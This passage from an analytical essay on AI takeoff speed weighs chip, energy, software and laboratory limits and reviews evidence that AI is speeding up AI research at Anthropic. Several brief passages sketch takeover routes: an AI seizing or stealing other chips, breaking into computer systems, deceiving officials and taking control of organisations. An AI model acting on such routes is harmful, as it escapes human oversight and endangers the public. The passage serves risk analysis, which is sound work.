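A calculation in the same work seems to show that chips are unimportant. If the computing power needed to run AI models keeps falling at its recent pace, a fixed stock of chips can run about ten times as many models each year. Multiplying this by the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chips gives a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI researchers, compared with growth of under 5 per cent for human researchers. Without any new chips, the number of AI researchers would apparently still grow tenfold each year.

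But much of that tenfold gain also comes from chips. Models get cheaper to run largely because developers train them better, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes the improvement in training to two trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, the first trend stops almost at once. The number of AI researchers would then grow about threefold a year, or ninefold if one includes an informal estimate from Anthropic for improvements made after the main training run.

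This matters because a software intelligence explosion would have to make up for the growth that came from adding chips. AI would have to make algorithmic progress about three times as fast as it is now to match the earlier 25-fold yearly increase, and even faster to exceed it. If AI speeds up research tenfold, the loss of chip growth hardly matters, but if it speeds it up only twofold, progress on fixed chips would be slower than before.

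Over a longer period, progress is forecast to slow if there is no explosion. The largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade. At 4.5-fold a year, this would take about six years. If algorithms improve in the same proportion as before, they add another factor of 1,000. The total is a ten-million-fold increase in effective computing power, roughly the gap between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4, which could answer hard questions about law and science. Spread over ten years, however, that is only a fivefold increase a year, compared with at least tenfold so far, so a takeoff would require AI to break these trends.

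### A million times better than the brain

The best-known estimate of the physical ceiling comes from a footnote in Yudkowsky's report. It starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for any operation that erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing 20 by E gives about 7 × 10²¹, the number of such operations that a perfect machine could carry out each second on the brain's power supply.

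Yudkowsky assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each is active about once a second on average, for a total of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. On the brain's 20 watts, the perfect machine could perform 70 million bit operations for each event. If it ran a million times as fast as the brain on the same power, it could still perform about 70. Yudkowsky considers this enough, and concludes that thought could go at least a million times as fast without colder, smaller, reversible or quantum computers.

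The weakest assumption is how often synapses are active. Yudkowsky found figures ranging from 0.003 to 10 times a second. After a millionfold speed-up, the machine would have about 23,000 bit operations per synaptic event at the lowest rate and only 7 at the highest. Elsewhere in his report, he describes a cruder count in which synapses fire around 100 times a second. That would leave less than one bit operation per event, too few for a millionfold speed-up. Once a second is more realistic, since most nerve cells are quiet most of the time, but nobody knows the rate well.

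Seventy bit operations may also be too few to do the work of a synapse. A synapse combines a signal with a stored strength, which resembles a multiplication, and a digital circuit may need thousands of bit operations to multiply two numbers. If matching a synapse takes 7,000, the headroom falls from a million to 10,000.

A useful machine also couldn't run at the minimum energy, because it would be extremely slow and random heat would constantly upset its results. Practical circuits use many times the minimum to make each operation reliable, and still more to move signals along wires. Yudkowsky notes that the brain also uses extra energy to send signals, because it must pump ions back across the cell membrane after every impulse, and he suggests that light in optical fibres would avoid this. Cooling the machine wouldn't help much on Earth, because the refrigerator would use at least as much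 energy as the colder circuits saved. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the minimum, but nobody has built a large one.

Yudkowsky has a separate argument about speed that doesn't depend on energy. Nerve cells fire far more slowly than chips switch, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. This makes very fast thinking plausible even if the estimate from heat is far too generous.

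### How close are present chips to the limit?

An Nvidia H100 uses about 700 watts and carries out roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If an arithmetic operation has to erase between 1,000 and 10,000 bits, the chip uses between 24,000 and 240,000 times as much energy as it theoretically needs.

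The H100's energy efficiency is surprisingly close to the brain's. By Yudkowsky's figures, the brain gets 5 × 10¹² synaptic events per joule, and the chip gets 1.4 × 10¹² operations. If one operation is equivalent to one synaptic event, the brain is only three or four times as efficient. A data centre as efficient as the brain could run 50 million minds on one gigawatt.

The practical limit for today's kind of chip is much lower than the theoretical one. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), added up the energy that chips lose in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. Their central estimate is that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of the time, which is between seven and eight doublings. Further gains would need a different technology.

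All of this headroom is in hardware, so using it means making new chips, a step that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario leaves until last. He thinks that by the time its code stops improving, the AI will be clever enough to bypass ordinary factories, perhaps with molecular machines. The millionfold estimate therefore supports his view of how far a takeoff could eventually go, but it adds very little to the case that the first few months would be fast. That case has to depend on software improvements.

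### How far could software go on the same chips?

Nobody has an equation like Landauer's for the limits of software, but the human brain provides one point of comparison. Eth and Davidson found that it learns roughly a hundred times more efficiently than the largest AI systems. If their comparison is fair, software must have room to improve by at least that much, because evolution has already produced a brain that efficient.

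Davidson and Tom Houlden go much further in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They assume that, after AI takes over AI research, software can still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, or at least a millionfold, before it reaches its limits. Effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

The basis for these figures is thin. One of the two explained in a comment that they had asked various people for ways software might become more efficient than the brain and for guesses at the size of the gains, then had others review the results. They made some allowance for further fundamental improvements after a reviewer pointed out that these were possible. The commenter called the limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on really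 dramatic explosions. That seems fair, but a wider range should also extend downwards and give more weight to an explosion that stops early.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, covers Tillman's doubts about one estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain. The estimate relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, which describes how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. By that law, the human brain is far too big for the small amount of data it learns from, and the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

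A honeybee has about a million nerve cells and a person about 86 billion, so the ideal brain is some 86,000 times smaller than a human one. It learns for a million years, about 33,000 times as long as the thirty years in which a person might become an expert. Total computation is size multiplied by learning time, so the bee-sized brain needs less than half as much as the human one. According to the scaling law, it should still be far more capable, because it divides the computation better between size and learning time. Once trained, it would need tens of thousands of times less computation to run, so the same chips could hold tens of thousands of times as many copies.

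I see good reasons to share Tillman's doubts. DeepMind fitted the law to language models that predict text, so applying it to a bee-sized brain means extrapolating enormously, and to a different kind of learner. The law describes average prediction error, and a tiny network might predict most things well but have no room for the rare and complicated ideas that research needs. The bee-sized brain would also need a million years of useful experience. An AI could get through that quickly by running many copies, but only if people or other AIs could supply enough new material to learn from.

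The honeybee comparison gives us more reason to doubt the top of the range than the bottom. Even without that comparison, the hundredfold gap to the brain remains, and it would be odd if evolution had found the best possible way to learn. But a hundredfold gain and a millionfold gain would lead to very different takeoffs, and we have no good evidence about which is more likely.

### A ceiling that mathematicians can prove

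For some narrower problems, researchers can find out exactly how much room for improvement is left. The Fourier transform, which engineers use in medical scanners and mobile phones, breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² operations for a signal with n data points. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about n log n, and for the next sixty years nobody found one whose number of operations grew more slowly with n.

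On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. Seven weeks later it had the complete answer. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the company proved that the transform takes about

n √(log n)

operations, and that no method can do with fewer. The proof, which a computer has checked, covers the standard model of such calculations, in which a machine may only add numbers and multiply them by constants.

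For a signal with about a billion points, log n is 30 (in base 2). Ignoring constant factors, the 1965 method was about 36 million times as fast as the obvious one. The new method can improve on it by a further factor of 5.5, and the S-curve ends there, because no amount of intelligence will find a third doubling within that model.

The example supports both sides of the takeoff argument. A sceptic can point out that sixty years after the big discovery, hardly anything was left to gain, and that the same may be true of many of the routines AI depends on. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that AI went from the first improvement on a sixty-year-old record to a proven optimum in seven weeks, with no new factories or laboratories. AI seems able to progress very quickly on problems that need only thought, but it can't increase the total improvement that is possible.

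No comparable proof exists for learning. AI researchers can also often replace an exact calculation with an approximation, or use a different design that doesn't need it. The transformer, for example, replaced earlier networks by performing different calculations rather than the same ones faster. So a limit on each part of a system doesn't establish a limit on the whole system.

### How much fits before new factories?

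An AI could also get more computing power by renting or taking over existing chips. In 2013, Yudkowsky discussed the objection that the first advanced AI might already be running on a large share of all available computing power, which would leave little more to acquire. He found this hard to analyse and couldn't rule it out. That possibility is more realistic now that the leading companies own or rent huge data centres. If an AI started with a tenth of the world's AI chips, taking over all the others would give it a one-time tenfold gain.

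The table converts each of these limits into doublings. For comparison, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes ten.

| Source of growth | Possible gain | Doublings | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing AI chips, starting from a tenth | 10-fold | 3.3 | Purchase, rental or theft |
| Two years of chip deliveries at the recent rate | 6-fold | 2.6 | Existing plans |
| Software that learns as efficiently as the brain | about 100-fold | 6.6 | Research on existing chips |
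| Software at Davidson and Houlden's limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | 20 to 53 | Research on existing chips |
| Today's kind of chip at its practical limit | about 200-fold | 7.6 | New chips and production machines |
| Yudkowsky's estimate from heat | about a million-fold | 20 | New kinds of hardware |

Software is the only entry that could be both very large and quick. If it can reach only the brain's efficiency, a takeoff on one company's chips would stall after six or seven doublings, and would need nearly all the world's other AI chips to reach ten. If even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is right, there is room for twenty doublings before anyone builds anything new, provided that the same chips can also run enough experiments. The last of those doublings would be slow, because returns to research fall to zero at the limit, but the first ten would be far from that limit.

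There may already be enough chips for AI to outnumber human researchers. A million H100s carry out about 10²¹ operations a second. That equals 100,000 or ten million human brains, depending on which of Yudkowsky's two ways of counting a brain's operations you use. Either number is far larger than the research staff of any AI company. Yudkowsky also says an AI wouldn't have to match the computing power of all humanity, since most people are not scientists, and he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough. His suspicion assumes that AI software uses its operations about as well as a brain does.

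Chips and energy therefore don't rule out a hard takeoff, but they make it depend almost entirely on software improvements. If those improvements run out early, growth slows to the pace of construction, and the rest of the rise takes years even with very clever planners. If they run out late, AI will already be far beyond human ability when growth slows. A takeoff over several years depends much less on when software improvements run out, because new factories and better chips would also have time to contribute.

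## Must a fast-thinking AI wait for the physical world?

A chip factory takes years to build, and even everyday research involves a lot of waiting. A biologist with a good idea for an experiment still has to grow the cells, and they would grow no faster for an AI. A seventy-two-hour wait for a laboratory to make a protein would feel like more than 8,000 years to an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person.

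In 1998 the philosopher Max More objected to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's suggestion that superhuman AI might transform the world within months or even days. More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower minds. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, while millions would bring swift progress without a sudden break. He also argued that even a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations it dealt with. He allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robots and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, already existed.

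In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More points out that companies used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expects a "surge" that would be very fast by historical standards but not instantaneous. Kurzweil replies that his own models imply at least a surge.

More's example is better evidence about material power than about AI ability. Thousands of companies had to change their habits before computers raised productivity across the economy, whereas an AI company only has to change its own. AI research also needs little physical handling. Its main instruments are computers, which an AI can operate directly, so it would mostly wait for chips to finish calculations.

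### Mathematicians and particle physicists

How long a fast-thinking AI must wait for the physical world depends on the field. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where almost the only limit is how fast people think, with particle physics, where progress depends on accelerators that are expensive and slow to build. He adds that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time.

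AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit this contrast. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

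The same contrast exists within physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on fifty unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under three dollars each. But someone still has to run an accelerator to find out whether a new particle exists.

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that major AI gains in biology had come more slowly than in mathematics or physics, because biology depends on laboratory work. This is probably right, but models also get far more practice at mathematics than at biology, because a computer can check millions of attempted proofs during training. Slow experiments therefore hold back an AI both when it learns a science and when it tries to make discoveries in it.

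### Could an AI shorten the wait?

Yudkowsky discusses this question through a series of replies and counter-replies. Technologies for sensing and moving things have improved more slowly than computers. If these trends continued, fast-thinking researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robot hands.

He replies that the trends come from a world in which human brains set the pace. Since most laboratories close overnight, few people have had a strong reason to build faster instruments. Once instruments became the limit, investors would earn the most by improving them, so they would fund that work.

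He concedes that building better instruments still takes longer than writing better algorithms. This delay could act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, which let the reaction grow but kept it slow. More money would shorten the delay but not remove it.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI could learn a great deal without new instruments. The modern world already has laboratories that make proteins to order, cameras that capture events lasting a trillionth of a second, and vast stores of data from which people may have learned only a small part of what they could. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century, by contrast, might need a long time to build advanced tools. He compares a fast AI to a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. It would draw every possible inference from the data it had, and plan its few physical actions to get faster tools as soon as possible.

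Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote that in some problems, a learner who can choose the questions learns far faster than one who has only old data from questions other people asked. Suppose a drug works only above a certain dose, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 milligrams. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the threshold to within a milligram in ten tests. A researcher with only old records of tests at random doses would need roughly a thousand records to do as well.

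But the ten well-chosen tests have to happen in sequence, so if each takes a month, they take ten months. An AI with a bigger budget could test 31 evenly spaced doses at once, which would narrow the range to 32 milligrams, and then test 31 more within that range. This would take 62 tests but only two months. With 1,023 tests at once, it would need one month.

Spending more money can therefore save the AI a lot of time, as long as it knows in advance which questions to ask. The AI still can't get an answer in less than a month. It also can't run experiments side by side when it needs the result of one to think of the next, which is common in unfamiliar areas of research.

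Yudkowsky concludes that an AI may well spend part of a takeoff waiting for the physical world, but that the total wait "may not seem very large from outside". This is plausible if the experiments take hours or days, but not if they include clinical trials or building a new accelerator. A hard takeoff in material power therefore needs a route that avoids such slow projects.

### The route through proteins

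Yudkowsky's preferred route relies on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a reply to More, listed solving the protein folding problem among the advances that would let an AI's computing power rise sharply. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argued that if an AI can predict a protein's shape by thought alone, "molecular nanotechnology is liable to follow very soon thereafter".

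In this scenario, the AI orders proteins it has designed and uses them to build improved versions of the ribosome, the structure in living cells that assembles proteins. These improved ribosomes then build more advanced machinery, until the AI can make much faster processors without an ordinary chip factory.

When Yudkowsky wrote this, some of the best work on protein structures came from volunteers playing an online game called Foldit. In November 2020, DeepMind nearly solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins. Its program, AlphaFold 2, won a contest to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. In July 2021, DeepMind published the method and released about 350,000 predicted structures, including one for nearly every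 human protein. The total later passed 200 million, which according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold is also some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's point about existing data. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over half a century, and it made better use of the patterns in them than anyone had before. But thought alone did not solve the problem. Without those structures, an AI that learned the same way would have had to wait for somebody to collect them.

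Six years after the contest, nobody has built molecular machines of the kind Yudkowsky described. Predicting protein shapes turned out to be only one of the steps. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, but a designer has to find a sequence that will do a particular job. The resulting protein must then bind to the right molecule, and perhaps move or drive a chemical reaction. Many such proteins must work together while water molecules constantly collide with them. To make processors, they would eventually have to handle materials very different from protein.

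So the claim that molecular machines would soon follow from structure prediction was wrong, at least when human scientists do the rest of the work. Yudkowsky could reply that in his scenario a superintelligence solved protein folding and then did the later steps itself. AlphaFold can't plan a research programme, and six years of work by human biologists can't show what a far more capable system would do. This is a fair defence of the possibility, but the case for it is weaker than it looked in 2013, when it seemed natural that an AI able to solve protein folding would be clever enough to do the rest. We now know that a specialised program can predict protein structures without being able to do any of the later steps.

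### Eleven per cent

General-purpose AI has since begun to design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that do this by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The article reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

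The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. OpenAI's models did much better when they started from molecules that already worked. They rewrote the binding regions of six nanobodies, a small type of antibody, and 70 per cent of the 182 new sequences bound. In a similar test on five antibodies used as medicines, 66 per cent of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

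A success rate of 11 per cent causes little delay by itself, because a laboratory can make and test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, twenty designs give a 90 per cent chance that at least one binds. Some targets are harder than others, so the real chance would vary.

The delay comes from having to do one round of testing after another. An AI building a molecular machine would have to get some parts working before it could design the parts that attach to them. The table shows how the waiting adds up, excluding any time the AI spends thinking.

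| Rounds in sequence | 3 days per round | 2 weeks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 5 months |
| 50 | 5 months | nearly 2 years |
| 200 | 20 months | nearly 8 years |

The fastest delivery time Yudkowsky mentions is three days, but that leaves no time for testing, so two weeks per round is more realistic. At that pace, the protein route takes a few months if ten rounds are enough and almost two years if it takes fifty. Nobody knows how many rounds it would take, because it has never been done.

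A better designer would need fewer rounds because more of its designs would work the first time. It could also replace some laboratory tests with simulations. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7 per cent to RFdiffusion's 27.8 per cent on a benchmark that scores protein designs by computer, but laboratories have not yet confirmed the result. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier project, says such tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins. For now, someone usually has to make a protein to find out whether it works.

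### Robots and human hands

An AI also needs someone or something to do the physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judged in March 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous in everyday settings as an extremely drunk person. The machinery can be precise. One surgical robot, with a human operator, can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. The hard part is getting software to control a robot that well in unfamiliar situations, and better AI could solve that problem.

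Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines succeeded 96 per cent of the time. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the best general-purpose model completed tasks with a simulated robot in 61 of 100 attempts.

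A success rate of 96 per cent may be good enough in a factory where a worker can pick up a dropped part. But if a laboratory procedure had fifty steps and failing any of them ruined it, a robot with the same success rate at each step would complete the procedure only 13 per cent of the time. Robots like these can help with experiments, but they couldn't yet run most laboratories alone.

Robots would also have to become cheap and plentiful. Mass-produced goods tend to get cheaper by about the same proportion each time total production doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a fall of about 27 per cent per doubling. If robots followed the same curve, making them ten times cheaper would take about seven doublings, so factories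 would have to increase the total number ever built roughly 150-fold, which they couldn't do in a few weeks.

An AI could hire people in the meantime. Laboratories already have skilled technicians, who might get much more done in a day with perfect instructions. This would let an AI begin physical work at once, but at human speed.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that, despite these delays, AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

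They first calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold by the end of the decade, or roughly double every year. This allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

They accept that this calculation treats research as pure thought, and that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow research down. To allow for this, they round the required increase up to a thousandfold and then multiply it by ten. Even the conservative scenario exceeds the new requirement by a factor of a thousand.

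MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think this allowance is large enough. Overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could raise it even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. AI could reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If equipment were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to choosing the best experiments. Companies would also have strong reasons to buy more equipment and run more experiments in parallel, using people at first and robots later.

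The point about averages is true, but a fast average doesn't mean that every technology arrives sooner. Suppose half of all fields advance twenty times as fast as now and the other half no faster. The average is then more than ten times the present pace, which gives the world a century of progress in a decade. But the slow half still advances by only ten years, and if a molecular factory depends on a discovery in that half, faster progress in the other fields doesn't help to build it.

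The tenfold allowance is also a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. As with compute in AI research, that assumption is false if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably right that many fields would speed up a great deal, but they have much less evidence that these would include the fields that matter most for physical power.

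Even if their forecast is right, the rapid transformation it describes would take several years, which is too slow to be a hard takeoff in material power. They expect robot-run industry to grow fairly gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Governments would have years to respond, though they would face new problems far more often than they are used to.

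### Cleverer before it is stronger

Physical delays therefore affect an AI's ability very differently from its material power. In AI research, mathematics and programming, an AI can do nearly all the work on computers, so the main physical limit is the supply of chips. Slow laboratories and clumsy robots don't rule out a takeoff of months in these fields. An AI would improve more slowly at designing proteins or medicines, because it would need laboratory results to learn which of its designs worked.

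Material power would probably take years to catch up. New factories, robots and power stations take time to build, and the only proposed way to avoid most of that time is molecular machinery that nobody knows how to make. A takeoff in material power within months would need that machinery to work after a few rounds of laboratory experiments. Present evidence doesn't rule this out, but gives little reason to expect it.

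In his contribution to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2000), Bostrom thinks a world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology might still change radically in a very short time, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. He also expects superintelligence to lead to nanotechnology fairly soon.

However long that world lasted, an AI could be dangerous in it without building anything. It might break into computer systems, deceive officials or pay people to act for it, all with existing technology. To transform the economy, an AI would have to work through slow human organisations, as More says, but it might need far less time to take control of some of them.

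## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI research happens mostly on computers, so a takeoff should be visible in that research well before it reaches factories and power stations. The rival views of takeoff make different predictions about the stage when AI does much of the research but people still direct it.

Someone who expects returns to run out predicts a one-off boost. Research speeds up as AI takes over the tasks it can do, then stays at the new pace because it is limited by the remaining human work, the supply of chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A gradualist expects steady acceleration, with each generation of AI adding about as much speed as the last. In an intelligence explosion, the acceleration itself increases, because faster research brings the next speed-up sooner or makes it larger.

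Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old pace. The table shows how the pace would change under each view, assuming that steady acceleration adds one unit of pace a year and that growing speed-ups double the pace every year.

| | Now | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off boost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady acceleration | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Growing speed-ups | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |

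A single doubling is consistent with all three rows. Similarly, if a pile's neutron count is twice the level from an outside source alone, k could have settled at 0.5, or it could be still rising and will pass 1.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best estimate of the present pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's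 internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range covers every six-month figure in the first three rows of the table, so even a second assessment next spring might not distinguish between the views.

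The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general score for AI models that the nine economists also used. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why the 1.4 figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

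Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. A one-off boost would produce a single jump, so the case for a lasting speed-up depends heavily on these few data points.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7. That multiplier corresponds to a k of 0.4 in the reactor comparison, well short of the threshold.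 But the calculation assumes that AI's contribution has stopped growing, and it is still growing quickly.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI must have sped up the research itself by much more than a factor of two, because AI does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data. If half of past progress came from research and half from growth in compute, research has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. If duplication is severe enough that λ is 0.5, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much research effort.

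This is impressive but doesn't clearly favour an explosion, because on these assumptions a ninefold increase in effort has only doubled progress.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid accelerating other developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

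METR found no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against the speedup being a one-off boost. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that best distinguishes the views. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

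### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

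Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

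A securities filing in early November said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings and judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, an amended filing said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic knows more about its future models than anyone else does, so its forecast deserves attention, but it adds no new measurement.

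Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The three views disagree about whether it does.

### People misjudge how much AI helps them

Earlier evidence, however, suggested that AI slowed individual programmers down. In a 2025 trial, METR gave sixteen experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. METR also had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

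In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The result probably understates the benefit, because by then many developers were leaving out of the study tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The 19 per cent slowdown is out of date, since the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because companies still rely on staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the summary counted a missing response as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises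 similar questions about the later fourfold figure, including what Anthropic asked its staff and how long they spent answering.

Code output is easier to measure than productivity, but harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then infinitely fast coding could at most double the output of both code and other work. If code output more than doubles, researchers must be using code in place of other work, or writing code that is worth less. For example, they might test many more ideas but find good ones no more often than before.

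Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to more than 26 per cent in August, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). But by Amdahl's law, even doing 26 per cent of the work instantly would make the whole only 35 per cent faster. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from help with the work that people still lead.

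### Six models apply for a job

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models in November on work its own staff do, and that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index. METR's main estimate uses a version of that index, which evidently can miss a large difference in practical ability.

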